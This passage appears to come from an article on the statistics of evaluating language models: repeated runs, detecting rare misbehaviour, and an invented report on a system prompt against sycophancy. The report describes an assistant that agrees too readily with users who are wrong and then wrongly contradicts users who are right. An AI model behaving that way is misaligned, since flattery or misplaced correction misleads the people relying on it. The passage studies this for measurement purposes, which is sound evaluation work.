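Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes using 50 answers per version, but the exact test can't detect any of them with only one answer per version. Running each version a second time lets an evaluation also report how many more items got worse between versions than between reruns of the same version.

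Ten runs also make the average more precise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Ten runs are still very few for judging a single item. An item that passed all ten runs before the intervention has to drop to five passes to reach the 5% significance level. With hundreds of items, the cut-off may be closer to 1%, and the item then has to drop to three passes. But ten runs are enough to estimate how changes are distributed across a large test, for example with the method by Vinayak and colleagues.

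### Rare misbehaviour

Even 50 runs are far too few for failures that are rare but serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a scenario, and an intervention raises this to 3%. By the formula used earlier for model updates, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires

*n* = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02² ≈ 760 runs per condition

Testing each scenario separately in an audit of 2,000 would take about three million runs, before any correction for testing so many, so the evaluator has to combine scenarios. Ten runs of each of 100 scenarios give 1,000 runs per condition, enough to detect a rise in their average rate from 1% to 3%. Such a rise would show that misbehaviour became more common across the set, but not in which scenarios.

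Pooling works badly if the whole rise comes from one scenario. If one scenario in 100 goes from 1% to 30% and the others stay at 1%, the average rises by 0.29 percentage points. Detecting that in the pooled data would take about 20,000 runs per condition, but about 30 runs of the affected scenario would be enough.

The evaluator can do both with the two-stage method suggested for model updates. In the first stage, the evaluator runs every scenario ten times with the intervention and pools the results. In the second, they rerun any scenario that failed at least twice. The scenario that fails 30% of the time has an 85% chance of being rerun. A scenario that fails 1% of the time has a 0.4% chance, so the other 99 would typically add at most one false lead.

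A mixed model with a term for each scenario and version can combine both steps. Because it pulls each scenario's estimate towards the average, the evaluator should publish the raw rates too.

### A report on an invented system prompt

Suppose a company's assistant agrees too easily with users who are wrong. The company writes a new system prompt that tells the assistant to correct mistakes, and tests the prompt on 400 items. In 60 of them the user is wrong about a dose of medicine, in 200 the user is wrong about something else, and in 140 the user is right. The company chooses these groups in advance and classes any failure in the medicine group as severe. It runs each item 50 times with the old prompt, 50 with the new one, and 50 with a sham prompt, which is the old prompt padded with neutral text to the length of the new one.

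| Group | Items | Average | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong | 200 | 77.0% → 85.0% | 52 | 14 | 100 | 34 |
| User right | 140 | 96.4% → 90.7% | 0 | 20 | 115 | 5 |
| User wrong about medicine | 60 | 98.3% → 98.3% | 0 | 0 | 58 | 2 |
| All | 400 | 87.0% → 89.0% | 52 | 34 | 273 | 41 |

The next table gives the losses and gains that a comparison of two single runs would find, averaged over all possible pairs of runs:

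| Comparison | Losses | Gains | Gross change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt → new prompt | 31.3 | 39.3 | 70.6 |
| Old prompt, rerun | 28.1 | 28.1 | 56.2 |
| New prompt, rerun | 28.7 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Old prompt → sham prompt | 29.5 | 29.5 | 59.0 |
| Sham prompt, rerun | 28.4 | 28.4 | 56.8 |

The remaining entries are:

- **Average change:** +2.0 points. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.5 for these 400 items, and 0.1 to 3.9 for similar items in the same mix.
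- **Excess over reruns:** 70.6 − 56.8 = 13.8 for the new prompt, and 59.0 − 56.5 = 2.5 for the sham.
- **Excess over the sham:** 13.8 − 2.5 = 11.3.
- **Reliable changes with the sham:** 4 items worse and 4 better.
- **Worst tenth of items:** a loss of 32 points on fresh runs (37 points on the runs used to choose them).
- **New severe failures:** one medicine item went from 50 passes in 50 runs to 47.
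- **Training seeds:** none, because the company didn't train the model. It tested one wording of the prompt.
- **Item-level results:** pass counts for all 400 items under each prompt.

The company can claim that the new prompt raised the average on this test and that at least about 30 items got worse. The test flagged 86 items as better or worse, of which about four could be false alarms. Even if all four were among the 34 declines, 30 would remain. The sham made far fewer items reliably worse, so most of the losses seem to come from the new prompt's content, not its length.

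The user was right on 20 of the 34 items that got worse. The new prompt makes the assistant correct mistaken users more often, but also contradict users who are right.

The company cannot claim that the prompt will reduce failures in real use. Excluding medicine, the score rose by 8.0 points when the user was wrong and fell by 5.7 when the user was right. If users are right more than 1.4 times as often as they are wrong, the prompt causes more failures than it prevents. The overall average change is positive only because the test contains so many mistaken users.

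The company can't claim that the other 366 items are unharmed, either, since 41 of them are inconclusive. It also can't call the prompt safe for questions about medicine. An item that never fails in 50 runs could still have a failure rate of almost 6%. The three new failures on one item could easily be chance (p = 0.24 on the exact test), but the company should run that item again before release. About 200 runs with each prompt would probably detect a rise from 1% to 6%.

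The excess of 13.8 is a sum of squared changes, though it is easy to misread as a number of items. Dividing it by 400 and taking the square root gives a typical change of 0.19. Subtracting the controls from the losses alone gives 31.3 − 28.4 = 2.9, which is even more misleading because it looks as if only three items got worse. The result is so low because items that improve also produce fewer chance losses, which offsets some of the real losses. Subtracting the sham's excess isolates the effect of the wording only if the effects of wording and length are unrelated from item to item.

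With one run per item, the company would have seen roughly 39 gains and 31 losses, and an average change of +2.0 points with an interval from about −2 to +6. The company could not have shown that the average rose, let alone which items got worse.

### Cost, leaked tests and gaming

The invented report needs 60,000 answers, while running each prompt once needs only 800. This is affordable for short questions. Xu and Wu's 135,000 answers used about 230 million tokens, including the prompts, which would cost $2,300 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Long conversations and tasks for AI agents can cost far more per run. NAAIMES advises balancing statistical power against the budget, and calls it an open question whether cheaper evaluations count as good practice. Evaluators with little money can still publish the one-run results and spend the rest on rerunning the severe items. The paired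 interval, the losses and gains, and the results by group need no extra runs.

Published test items can end up in the training data of later models, which then score too well. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that openness also helps developers remove known test items from their training data, but this helps only if developers do so. The paper's other, more dependable suggestions are to keep some items back, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a delay. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers never see.

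An evaluator can also publish pass counts under item numbers and keep the text private. Readers can then recalculate every figure in the invented report, but they can't find out what the lost items have in common. For example, the paper on item-level data reports an analysis of 1,000 questions meant to test deduction about which animals fear which others. The questions fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Models may therefore have been choosing the most plausible animal instead of reasoning, which nobody could have noticed without reading the items.

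A developer can lower the share of losses by adding easy items. If the company in the example adds 600 items that the assistant always passes, the share reliably worse drops from 8.5% to 3.4%, though the same 34 items got worse. Evaluators should therefore report counts as well as percentages, and state how many items had an uncertain outcome to begin with. A developer can also run too few trials, which would show up in the inconclusive share, or choose an especially disruptive sham to make the real prompt look better. Committing to the sham, the test, the threshold and the groups in advance prevents much of this, and publishing both excesses makes an unusual sham easy to spot.

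A developer might also preserve a model's old mistakes to avoid introducing new ones. Reporting gains beside losses makes this visible, because both counts would be low.

Experience in medicine suggests that a checklist alone won't change reporting much. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed studies covering 522 trials and found that the share of trials following the 2004 rules for reporting harms ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the item. Reporting had improved only slightly since the rules came out. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found a median adherence of 50% to the 2022 version in eight trials, though most of those trials predate that version.

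Enforcement by journals may help more. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, which found that reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, though endorsement may not have been the cause. For language models, the most useful requirement would probably be to release item-level results, because other researchers could then calculate many of the figures that a developer leaves out.
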